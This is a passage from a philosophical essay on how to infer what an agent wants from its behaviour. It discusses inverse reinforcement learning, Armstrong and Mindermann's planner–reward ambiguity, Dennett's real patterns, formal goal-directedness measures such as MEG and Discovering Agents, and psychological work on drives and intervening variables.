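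In practice, researchers pick one of the equivalent rewards by adding a condition, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls a normalisation constraint. This constraint comes entirely from the interpreter, which is harmless unless someone takes the chosen reward as evidence that the program really dislikes moving its queen.

### A chess player who loses

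All of this assumes that the agent is rational, or irrational in a simple and known way. Suppose a beginner loses a chess game in four moves, and we know her whole policy, meaning we could predict her move in any position. We would like to say that she wants to win but plays badly.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides such an explanation into a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is a function that takes any reward and returns a policy, so it contains everything between wanting something and acting, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The paper also defines the negative of a planner, −*p*, by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so −*p* treats whatever the agent wants as something to avoid. At least five pairs are compatible with the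 beginner's play.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Winning is good | Pursues the reward but overlooks simple threats |
| Losing is good | Avoids the reward and overlooks simple threats |
| 1 for each move her policy picks, 0 for any other | Fully rational |
| −1 for each move her policy picks, 0 for any other | Fully anti-rational |
| 0 for everything | Makes her moves whatever the reward is |

If she simply wanted to lose, her play would not be rational, because a rational player with that aim would lose faster. The reward in the third row fits her play exactly, and it works like the teleo-environment that punishes any departure from a policy. The planner in the last row does not depend on its reward, so it is compatible with every reward, whether for winning, for losing or for something unrelated to the game, such as rain.

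Watching her play more games won't help, because we have already assumed that we know how she would play any game. The problem differs in this respect from the one Amin and Singh solved. If we assume instead that she is rational apart from random slips, we get the wrong answer whenever her mistakes are systematic. For example, if she falls into the same trap every time, we would conclude that she wants to.

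The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about rewards that an agent cannot observe reliably. The theorem implies that whatever a coach does, some reward compatible with her play makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

### Choosing the simplest pair

The anti-rational player seems contrived, which suggests looking for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

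Suppose the shortest program for the beginner's policy is a million bits long, and that each simple conversion adds at most 100 bits. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives us the policy, so no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. We can also build the last pair in the table from the policy by adding an instruction to ignore the reward, so that pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the shortest possible. The same reasoning applies to the third and fourth pairs. I made up these figures, but the argument holds as long as conversions take few bits.

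This shows that the odd pairs are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is more complex, and their reasons are mostly qualitative. The intended pair has to capture how far each action falls short of what the person wanted. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking of a high but irrelevant number, and a good account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so any particular pair involves choices that the policy doesn't settle. Finally, many people have looked for a simple procedure that gets from behaviour to the intended pair, and nobody has found one.

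These reasons don't establish the conjecture, because an explanation can contain more information than the behaviour it explains and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. If the beginner chooses her moves by planning how to satisfy a wish to win, the shortest program for her policy may work by running her planner on that wish. The intended pair would then be about as short as any other, and the planner that ignores its reward would contain the intended pair plus a wrapper. If her moves instead come from a jumble of habits, the shortest program may contain nothing that resembles a wish to win.

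The same reasoning might also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people accept. We could replace the laws of physics with a single law that history goes exactly as it does, and specify no initial conditions. The cases may differ, since physicists can apply the same laws to other starting conditions, while we can't give the beginner's planner another reward without already knowing what she finds rewarding.

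The pair in which she wants to lose is harder to rule out, because it differs from the intended pair by only two minus signs. If these add two bits to its description and each bit halves a pair's probability, simplicity makes the wish to win only four times as probable as the wish to lose. In a programming language where planners minimise by default, the wish to lose would be more probable, so our conclusion about what she wants would depend on a convention of the language.

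Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a pair's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Someone could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes pages to write. They restrict their result to languages in which the basic conversions are short. This seems fair, but nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable.

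They also consider complexity measures that count running time. The planner in the third row of the table finds the best move by comparing every legal move, and it runs the beginner's policy each time to check whether she would make that move. With 30 legal moves, that is about 30 times the work, but if the measure adds the logarithm of the running time, the penalty is only about five bits. A planner that can read the reward's code can avoid even this by running the policy once, and the planner that ignores its reward does no extra work. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each odd pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex might still allow a mixture, such as a beginner who ignores her reward when she plays White and is fully rational when she plays Black.

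### Charity

If neither behaviour nor simplicity shows that the beginner wants to win, we have to explain why we are so sure of it. Donald Davidson's answer, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and later papers, was that interpreting anyone requires a principle of charity, which means assuming that most of their beliefs are true by our own lights and that their attitudes are broadly coherent. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the handsome yawl. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you and hasn't misjudged the position of a mast. Davidson thought that without charity we would have no reason to count the companion as having beliefs, so he didn't treat it as a useful guess that might turn out false.

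David Lewis, in a 1974 paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, listed charity among several constraints. Another was that the beliefs and desires we attribute must give the person good reasons for acting as they do. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that this sort of fit with behaviour leaves interpretation radically indeterminate, so we need charity to choose among the attributions that fit. The attitudes we charitably attribute should be reasonable given the person's life, but they needn't be right, since someone who has been systematically deceived ought to have false beliefs.

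The beginner learned the rules last week and entered a tournament, and people who do that usually want to win and often overlook threats. Lewis's principle therefore selects the first row of the table. Her history is evidence about the world, although it goes beyond a record of her inputs and outputs at the board. But we supply the standard that makes winning a reasonable thing to want, so the constraint comes at least partly from the interpreter. The principle is also less reliable for systems unlike us. For example, we have little idea what a program could reasonably want after playing ten million games against itself.

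Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion by another route. People judge each other's rationality all the time and often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. In a later essay, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong gives the example of regret. If the beginner groans "I shouldn't have done that", we take the move to have been a mistake. But the groan is also behaviour, part of her policy like any other output, and we assume that it is evidence against the move. An interpreter who thinks she wants to lose can treat the groan as one more perverse output of her planner.

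### Is one of the attributions right?

Several attributions still fit her behaviour, and one response is that there is no further fact about what she wants. Armstrong defends a version of this view in *preferences as an instinctive stance*. He treats a claim about someone's preferences as an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's purpose was prediction, for which all five pairs in the table are equally good. Armstrong's purpose is to find out what people want so that someone can give it to them, and for that the pairs differ enormously. We find one pair natural because we evolved the ability to understand other people by treating them as like ourselves. An artificial intelligence that knew everything about human behaviour might conclude that we are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view it would not be wrong.

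A serious drawback of that view is that a coach who decides that the beginner wants to lose, and helps her lose, would not be mistaken about her. Dennett's position is milder, since he accepts that rival schemes may fit the behaviour equally well but also holds that they describe a real pattern in it.

Some would say that there is a fact about what an agent wants, and that we have to look inside the agent to find it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that supports this. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards. If we could read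 her algorithm, we might see whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when she expects to win or to lose.

This works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" stands for that. A brain has no labels, so we would first have to work out what each state represents, which is a new problem of interpretation. Internal structure may not determine the sign either. One chess program might pick the move with the highest score and another the move with the lowest penalty, but it would be odd to say that they want different things.

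Some systems may also lack any internal structure that would settle what they want. In an earlier essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses another. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it, perhaps it wants to press the second and the switch lets it, or perhaps the switch changes what it wants. We know its complete algorithm but still can't tell which description is right. One reader replied that we might as well ask what a retractable pen wants, but that a chess program which scores positions and picks the best does have a reward. On that view, there are facts about what a system wants only if it has the right structure.

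A third response is to accept as true only what all good attributions have in common. McCarthy proposed this for machines, and Amin and Singh's treatment of units follows the same idea. Davidson compared rival interpretations with temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same facts in different numbers. In the opening example, both rewards make the knight better than the queen by 2 overall when γ is ½, so we can say the program prefers the knight. The rewards differ on whether the program likes having its queen out, so we should not say that it does.

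This works well for agents that we already take to be rational. But the beginner's five pairs have only her policy in common, since one gives her no desires and others give her opposite ones. We can say something about what she wants only if "good" already excludes most of these pairs. If we use charity to exclude them, the claim that she wants to win is true only relative to a standard of reasonableness that we supplied.

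## Choosing among attributions by prediction and simplicity

The five explanations of the beginner's chess all reproduce her policy exactly, so they predict her moves equally well. But when an observer has seen only a few of her games, some attributions will predict her next game better than others, and some take far less work to state and use. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) judges attributions by both prediction and simplicity. A good one lets us predict behaviour from much less information than a description of the system's parts would need, even if it is sometimes wrong.

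### Bars and noise

Dennett's simplest example is a set of six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program drew every row by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Random noise then changed some of the dots. The bars are obvious in some frames but invisible in the noisiest one.

A frame's bit map gives the colour of each of its 900 dots, so sending it takes 900 bits. Dennett holds that a frame contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a frame shows bars with nine dots wrong. Locating each wrong dot takes about ten bits, so "bars, except at these nine places" takes roughly 90 bits, plus a few to describe the bars. Two of Dennett's frames have 25% noise, or about 225 wrong dots, and listing those the same way would take 2250 bits.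 A more efficient code, which uses the fact that right dots outnumber wrong ones by three to one, needs about 730. The bars in these frames therefore still count as a real pattern, but describing the frames this way saves less than a fifth of the bits.

We could shorten a description by naming one frame "A" and transmitting only that letter. Dennett replies that a description must belong to a system that can describe any frame, and that names for all possible frames would be as long as their bit maps. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a system could give one chosen frame a one-bit name and make every other name one bit longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had the same difficulty with languages designed to favour one explanation.

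We save far more computation with a chess player. Dennett imagines one built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each tick according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. To predict its next move from the rule for cells, we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. If we treat it as a chess player, we only have to look for a good move. This prediction may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

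We also need a key that matches clusters of cells to the chess moves they stand for. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) bases a stricter criterion on how hard it is to interpret a system in this way. If a system instantiates a pattern well, a short program can do the interpreting. We could read a game of chess into drifting clouds, but our key would have to list the moves one at a time.

### Jones, Brown and Ella

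Dennett's two interpreters, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones predicts from the plain bar pattern and treats everything else as noise. Brown has found some regularity in that noise, so his rule is more complicated but fails only 5% of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich because his rule is much quicker to use. Suppose Jones is wrong a third of the time and both bet at even odds. Brown then gains 0.90 of his stake per bet and Jones gains 0.33, so Jones keeps up if he can place 2.7 bets for each one Brown places.

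Jones and Brown then interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if she does, Brown need not have understood her better. Jones can put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If both schemes predict well over the long run, and neither man can improve his own by studying his failed predictions, there may be no further fact about which one gives her real beliefs. Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius doesn't cover this case, because using one scale rather than the other never leads to conflicting predictions about the weather.

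Dennett's conclusion is hard to accept in Ella's case, probably because we don't think a suicide and a dinner order should count equally in anyone's record. He could reply that the importance of each error depends on the interpreter's purposes, and he does say that the choice between two such patterns is pragmatic. But he also thinks some interpretations are simply wrong. An interpreter who insists that Ella didn't want to die may end up claiming that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. *Real Patterns* gives no formula for weighing an interpretation's errors against its length, so we can't use it to decide when such a defence has become too elaborate.

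### Agents against devices

Bayes' theorem supplies a way to do the weighing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a sequence of outputs *y*, given the inputs *x*. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from what has happened so far. An agent has a goal *u* and takes one of the best actions for achieving it, except for some proportion of errors. The observer gives every device *d* a weight *w*(*d*) and every goal a weight *w*(*u*), with each set of weights adding up to 1, and calculates

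D(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*d*) · P(*y* | *x*, *d*) and G(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*u*) · P(*y* | *x*, *u*).

If the observer thinks beforehand that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device, the probability that it is an agent is

P(agent | *y*, *x*) = G(*y* | *x*) / (G(*y* | *x*) + D(*y* | *x*)).

The formula favours simple explanations without a separate rule for simplicity. A large class of candidates divides its weight among many members, so each candidate starts with little.

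Orseau and colleagues apply this idea informally to some of Dennett's examples. We could say a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent. They also consider the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A system can therefore be an agent in this sense without doing any planning.

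Their experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device chooses the triangle's next move using only its last move and what is in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ such devices before we allow for randomness. The experimenters chose the triangle's path themselves. The scores below are −ln D and −ln G, and an explanation that scores 2.3 lower than its rival is ten times as probable.

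| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for magenta, then turns to green; goals may change | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| The same path; goals may not change | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

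Most of these results are as expected. The straight run to the magenta balloon is over 900 times as probable under the agents as under the devices. The slow run to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's, because a device would be unlikely to reach the balloon at all. The published figures for the wall-following run are inconsistent, but every reading of them heavily favours the devices. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device, but this doesn't mean that the devices describe it well. A rule that gave each direction a probability of ¼ at every step would score 138.6 and beat both the agents and the devices.

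The path that changes direction shows how much the attribution depends on which explanations the observer considers. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device, but if it may switch goals, the same movement makes the odds hundreds of trillions to one that it is an agent. The wall-following path might also look more purposeful if the possible goals, which are only the balloons, included "stay away from walls".

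We could try to avoid choosing which devices to include by including every device that a computer could run, with a weight of 2^(−length) for a program of that length. But one such program contains a general planner, so any agent can also be described as a device, using a program that is longer by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider weights that also penalise programs for running slowly. But then almost everything may look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time their planning takes. They suggest compensating by giving a goal of length *ℓ* a weight of 2^(−2*ℓ*) instead of 2^(−*ℓ*). This may work, but they suggest it because the first weights gave the wrong answer.

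McGregor and colleagues question whether anyone can separate agents from other systems this way, even in principle, because every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some goal and environment. Orseau and colleagues' observer avoids this problem by ruling out most such goals, or giving them low probability, before looking at the behaviour.

### Scoring a goal against chance

An observer may not need to sort systems into two kinds. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it has a certain goal than if we guess at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a utility function *U* and a model of how the system's actions affect the world. An agent pursuing *U* might do so well or badly. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach,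 we therefore take the most random policy *m* that reaches it. Choosing the most random one avoids crediting the goal with predictions that don't follow from it. We then see which of these policies best predicts the system's actual policy π:

MEG(π) = max over *m* of E[Σ (log *m*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions, *a* is the action it takes, *s* is what it can observe, *n* is the number of actions available, and the average E is over what happens when the system follows π.

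Suppose a mouse sees that there is cheese on its left or its right, and goes towards it 90% of the time. The policy that best predicts this also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.9, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's action is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

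MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If Dennett's lectern has only one possible output, it scores zero for every goal, because we could already predict its behaviour perfectly by guessing. Dennett reached the same conclusion about the lectern for nearly the same reason.

But a mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. We then wouldn't say that the mouse pursues the cheese, but we still couldn't tell a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that wants it and plans so as not to get it. The measure doesn't always separate ends from means either. If the mouse can affect its food only by pressing a lever, it scores at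 least as high for some goal concerning the lever as for any goal concerning the food.

Their experiments use a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top row between the start and the goal. Wind blows the player one square further up with probability 0.3. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 for any other square. They measured MEG for this reward function, and also used a neural network to search for the reward function with the highest MEG.

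In one experiment, the player followed the best policy except when it made random errors at a set rate. With an error rate of 10%, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best reward the search found. At 50% the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero. The gap at 10% is surprisingly large for a player that usually does the right thing. This is probably because MEG models a competent agent as more likely to avoid a mistake the more reward it would lose, whereas this player was as likely to blunder towards the cliff as anywhere else. A low score may therefore mean only that a system's mistakes don't fit this model. Unlike the competent agent in MEG, Orseau and colleagues' agents make all mistakes equally often.

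In the other experiment, the player made no errors, but the goal covered more squares.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the player was trying to. The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows. The score for the reward found by search stays high because the player always heads for the nearest squares of the goal, and so behaves as if it wanted only those. In the top row, the search found a reward that scores worse than the true one, so it evidently missed the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the method gives only a lower bound when it has to search for the reward.

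MEG relies on the choice of variables, whereas Orseau and colleagues rely on weights. If the goal may concern the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because the system could want to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. If the goal concerns something the observer never thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low.

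### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper argues for this test with the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything designed to do so, but it isn't trying to, and it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

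They also object that the method of Orseau and colleagues, which looks only at what a system does, might count the rock as an agent. This seems a little unfair, since a device that never moves is very easy to describe. Their better criticism is that if a system makes a single choice between two actions, its behaviour is already as short as any description of it, so we learn nothing by trying to compress it.

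In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If we lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. It should also go left if we instead change the ice so that the mouse slides to the wrong square with probability 0.75. If we make both changes, it should go right again.

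Kenton and colleagues call such a change an intervention on a mechanism. A mechanism is the rule that determines how one thing depends on others. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has decided how to act, is a different kind of intervention. It shows only what happens under the mouse's present rule, because the mouse has no chance to revise it. To see whether the rule changes, we have to alter the ice or the cheese for many trials and let the mouse learn.

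Ordinary inputs therefore aren't enough, because however many we give a system, we learn only how it responds to them. If the mouse learns from experience, its adaptation is part of its policy in the broad sense, because its inputs include the results of earlier trials. But we can't tell from a record of inputs and outputs which inputs the mouse's own actions caused. The experimenter changed the effects of those actions herself, so she knows that they are different.

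A thermostat's policy doesn't adapt in this way. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally wouldn't adapt.

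Mechanism interventions can also separate ends from means. Suppose we make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, it will stop adapting to changes in the ice, so if it still adapts, it cares about its position for some other reason. MEG cannot test this, because it uses only the system's behaviour in its actual circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues concede that interventions might help to distinguish a system's true goals from others that merely happen to predict its behaviour.

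A mouse that doesn't adapt may not want the cheese, or it may not have noticed that anything changed. Chisholm would have recognised this weakness in the definition. Kenton and colleagues therefore require the mouse to be aware of the change, which means it must have a belief. They suggest that repeated trials can make it aware, but then we have to decide how many are enough, and a slow learner may be mistaken for something that isn't an agent, such as a rock. Their proof that the method finds the right decisions and goals assumes that agents choose what is best for them after every intervention.

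The result also depends on how the observer sets up the problem. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify which variables count as mechanisms. They describe two versions of essentially the same mouse, one with mechanisms labelled and one without, and the method finds an agent only in the first. Their own measure gives both the same score. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nevertheless uses the idea of adaptation to define agency in AI systems by what they do, not by what, if anything, they experience.

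### How people do it

Observers in everyday life seem to make a similar calculation. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people work out how a rational planner would pursue each possible goal, then reason backwards from what they see:

P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) · P(goal).

Suppose a figure is equally likely to want to go left or right, and steps towards its goal 90% of the time. After one step to the left, the probability that it wants to go left is 0.9. After two, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

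To test the idea, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people a figure moving through a simple maze towards one of several marked places, and asked them at various points where it was going. They varied the position of the goals and whether a wall had a gap in it, since a figure that walks past a gap probably doesn't want what lies directly beyond it. They compared people's ratings with those of several models. When the figure changed course, a model that allowed its goal to change on the way fitted better than one that gave it a single fixed goal. Orseau and colleagues based their switching agents on this finding.

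In 2017, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, with Julian Jara-Ettinger, extended the method to beliefs. In their experiments a hungry student looks for a food truck, and a building hides one of the two places where trucks can park. Suppose he walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. We naturally conclude that he was hoping for a third truck and thought it might be there. The model makes the same inference, and people's ratings generally followed it closely, though more closely for desires than for beliefs. It can attribute a belief and a desire together from one short walk because it is given what the student can see from each point on his route and, as Bennett's rule requires, makes his beliefs depend on what his senses could have picked up.

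These experiments are evidence about how people attribute beliefs and desires, but they don't show that the attributions are correct. The experimenters gave the participants and the model the same short list of goals, which left out possibilities such as the student wanting to inspect the building, or trying to avoid lunch and repeatedly failing. An observer outside the laboratory has to decide which of these possibilities to take seriously.

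### Which candidates to allow

A defender can reply that all model comparison works like this. A statistician deciding whether a line or a curve fits some measurements also has to choose which curves to consider and how probable each one is beforehand, but we still treat the measurements as evidence. An observer can also fix the list of goals before looking at the behaviour and test the result on new behaviour, which rules out wishes invented to fit the behaviour, like the lectern's.

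The observer's starting weights also matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose the device that correctly describes a system starts with a weight of one in a million. However long the observer watches, the total log loss of the weighted average of all the devices' predictions will exceed the correct device's by at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. Over ten thousand outputs, that is about 0.0014 nats per output. Two observers who start with very different weights will therefore eventually make similar predictions, as long as both gave the correct device some weight.

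But observers can agree about predictions and still disagree about attributions. If two attributions give every possible action the same probability, as the beginner's five do, watching her actions won't change the odds the observer first set between them. A statistician can also have two formulas for the same curve, but this doesn't worry her because she only wants the curve to predict the next measurement. The comparison with statistics therefore supports using these methods to predict what the beginner will do, but not to find out what she wants.

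## What positing internal motivational states adds

Attributions of belief and desire that fit the beginner's chess moves equally well can still differ about what is going on inside her, and we usually care about this difference. When we say that a rat drinks because it is thirsty, we mean that something inside the rat connects a day without water to its drinking. Thirst in this sense is a motivational state that we posit to explain the rat's behaviour. It may correspond to something inside the rat, or it may only be a convenient way to organise a record of what the rat does.

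### Nine links or six

In 1959, the psychologist Neal Miller considered three ways of making a rat drink. An experimenter can withhold water for some hours, feed the rat dry food, or give it a dose of salt solution. Miller also considered three ways to measure the effect: how fast the rat presses a bar that delivers water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine the experimenter must add to the water to stop the rat drinking. We need nine links to describe how each cause affects each measure. If every cause acts on a single variable called thirst, and thirst acts on every measure, we need only six. Psychologists call thirst an intervening variable because it comes between the causes and the measures.

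Linking each of *n* causes directly to each of *m* measures takes *n* × *m* links, while linking them all through one variable takes *n* + *m*. With ten causes and ten measures, the variable reduces the number of links from 100 to 20. With two of each, there are four links either way, so the variable saves nothing. If an observer studies only one cause, the variable adds one link.

The single variable is also easier to refute than nine separate links. Suppose a day without water and a certain dose of salt each make a rat drink 15 millilitres, and a thirstier rat always drinks more. If both treatments affect behaviour only through thirst, they make rats equally thirsty, so the rats must also press the bar equally fast and tolerate equally bitter water. With nine separate links, the rats could drink the same amount but differ on the other two measures.

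### Measures that come apart

Measures of a single drive often disagree. Miller's three measures of thirst did not change together in the hours after a dose of salt, and hunger provides a clearer example. In 1950, Miller, Bailey and Stevenson reported that rats with damage to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ate more than healthy rats when food was freely available. But they worked less hard for food, and less quinine was enough to stop them eating it. If a single hunger variable drove all these measures, the damaged rats would have to be both hungrier and less hungry than healthy ones. Perhaps the damage changed the link between hunger and only one of the measures. But explaining every discrepancy this way soon requires as many links as a theory without the hunger variable.

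In *Unitary Drives* (1959), the ethologist Robert Hinde used such evidence to criticise drive explanations in general. Researchers at the time often explained a whole class of activities by one drive, for example attributing fighting, courtship and nest-building to a reproductive drive. Hinde objected that the activities in such a class often vary independently. He accepted that the idea of drives could help an observer sort behaviour roughly at an early stage, but thought it hindered more detailed work. Explanations by drives can also become circular, as when we say that an animal eats because its hunger is high, but know its hunger is high only because it eats. Miller's diagram avoids this circle as long as several independent causes and measures agree, but Hinde doubted that they do.

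If a theory with one intervening variable fails, adding a second may fix it, but the theory also needs more links. Two variables between three causes and three measures can need twelve links, while connecting each cause directly to each measure takes nine. With ten causes and ten measures, even four variables need at most eighty links, compared with a hundred direct ones. Later physiology supports dividing thirst into more than one variable. Salt draws water out of the body's cells, bleeding reduces the fluid outside them, and going without water does both. Each of these two changes makes an animal drink through a partly separate mechanism.

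### Needs without goals

Even if hunger and thirst are real states of an animal, the animal need not represent eating or drinking as a goal. The zoologist David McFarland argued for this in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989). He called a system "goal-directed" only if it contains an explicit representation of a goal and uses it to guide its behaviour. He thought that animals generally divide their time between competing needs instead, and that holding on to one represented goal would interfere with this trade-off.

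A simple model shows how an animal could do this. The tendency to perform an activity is the size of the deficit multiplied by the strength of the cue that the animal can satisfy it. Suppose an animal has a water deficit of 6 and a food deficit of 4, with cue strengths of 0.5 for water and 0.9 for food. Its tendency to drink is 3 and its tendency to eat is 3.6, so it eats, although it lacks more water than food. A mouthful lowers the food deficit to 3 and the tendency to eat to 2.7, and now it drinks. (An animal that followed this rule strictly would switch after almost every mouthful. A cost for changing activity gives it longer meals.)

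An observer could describe this animal as wanting food and water and sensibly weighing one against the other. The description is more than an as-if claim, because the two deficits help to cause what the animal does. But the animal has no internal goal structure, since nothing in the model represents a full stomach or a drink at the pond. In some control systems, a deficit is measured against a target level, and that target is a represented goal. But a deficit can affect behaviour without a represented target. A shrunken cell can send a stronger signal than a full one without anything comparing its size with a stored target.

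Miller's variable need not exist inside the animal. Suppose thirst turns out to be the number of hours since the rat last drank, plus two for each gram of dry food and five for each dose of salt. An experimenter can calculate this number from written records alone. It predicts all three measures, but it is a summary of the rat's history, and the rat's body may produce the behaviour without ever combining these factors into a single total. In 1948, the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl had proposed terms for this distinction. They used "intervening variable" for a quantity that only summarises observations, and "hypothetical construct" for something that a theorist supposes to exist in the animal.

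### A state between past and future

However, the rat drinks more today because it had no water yesterday. Unless the past can act across a gap in time, the rat must now be in some internal condition that it would not be in if it had drunk. This argument is the basis of temporal factorisation.

In *Temporal Factorisation* (2007), Treur starts from rules in which a past pattern implies a future one, such as "if the rat has had no water for a day, it will drink when it finds a bottle". He splits each rule in two by positing a present state. A day without water implies that the rat is thirsty now, and being thirsty now implies that it will drink when it finds a bottle. Treur also uses this step outside psychology, to connect differential equations with transition systems in computer science, which specify how each state of a program leads to the next.

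The 2005 paper *States of Change* compares desire and intention with momentum, energy and force. A photograph of a ball in mid-air shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Two photographs taken a moment apart show its velocity, and if we also know its mass, we can work out its momentum. We can then treat momentum as a property the ball has now and forget the earlier photographs. Similarly, a desire would be a present property that we work out from the past and use to predict the future.

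The comparison with momentum makes it seem more legitimate to posit desires, but it also sets a high standard for them. Physicists use the same momentum to predict collisions, orbits and the recoil of a gun, whereas the hunger that predicted how much Miller's brain-damaged rats would eat failed to predict how hard they would work for food. *States of Change* also examines dynamical systems theory, which describes thinking with quantities that change over time instead of with symbols. Some supporters of the theory hoped it would make internal states less mysterious, but according to the paper, it is no better than the symbolic approach at explaining how the posited states relate to anything real.

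We can always split a rule in this way by letting the present state be "having had exactly this history". These states add no new information, and there is one for every possible history. We can get more useful states by merging histories if, whatever inputs come next, the system would respond with the same outputs and the same probabilities. Researchers in computational mechanics, a field that studies how much of its past a process has to retain, call these merged groups causal states. McGregor and colleagues point out that a transducer, which describes how a system will behave from now on, contains the same information as a causal state.

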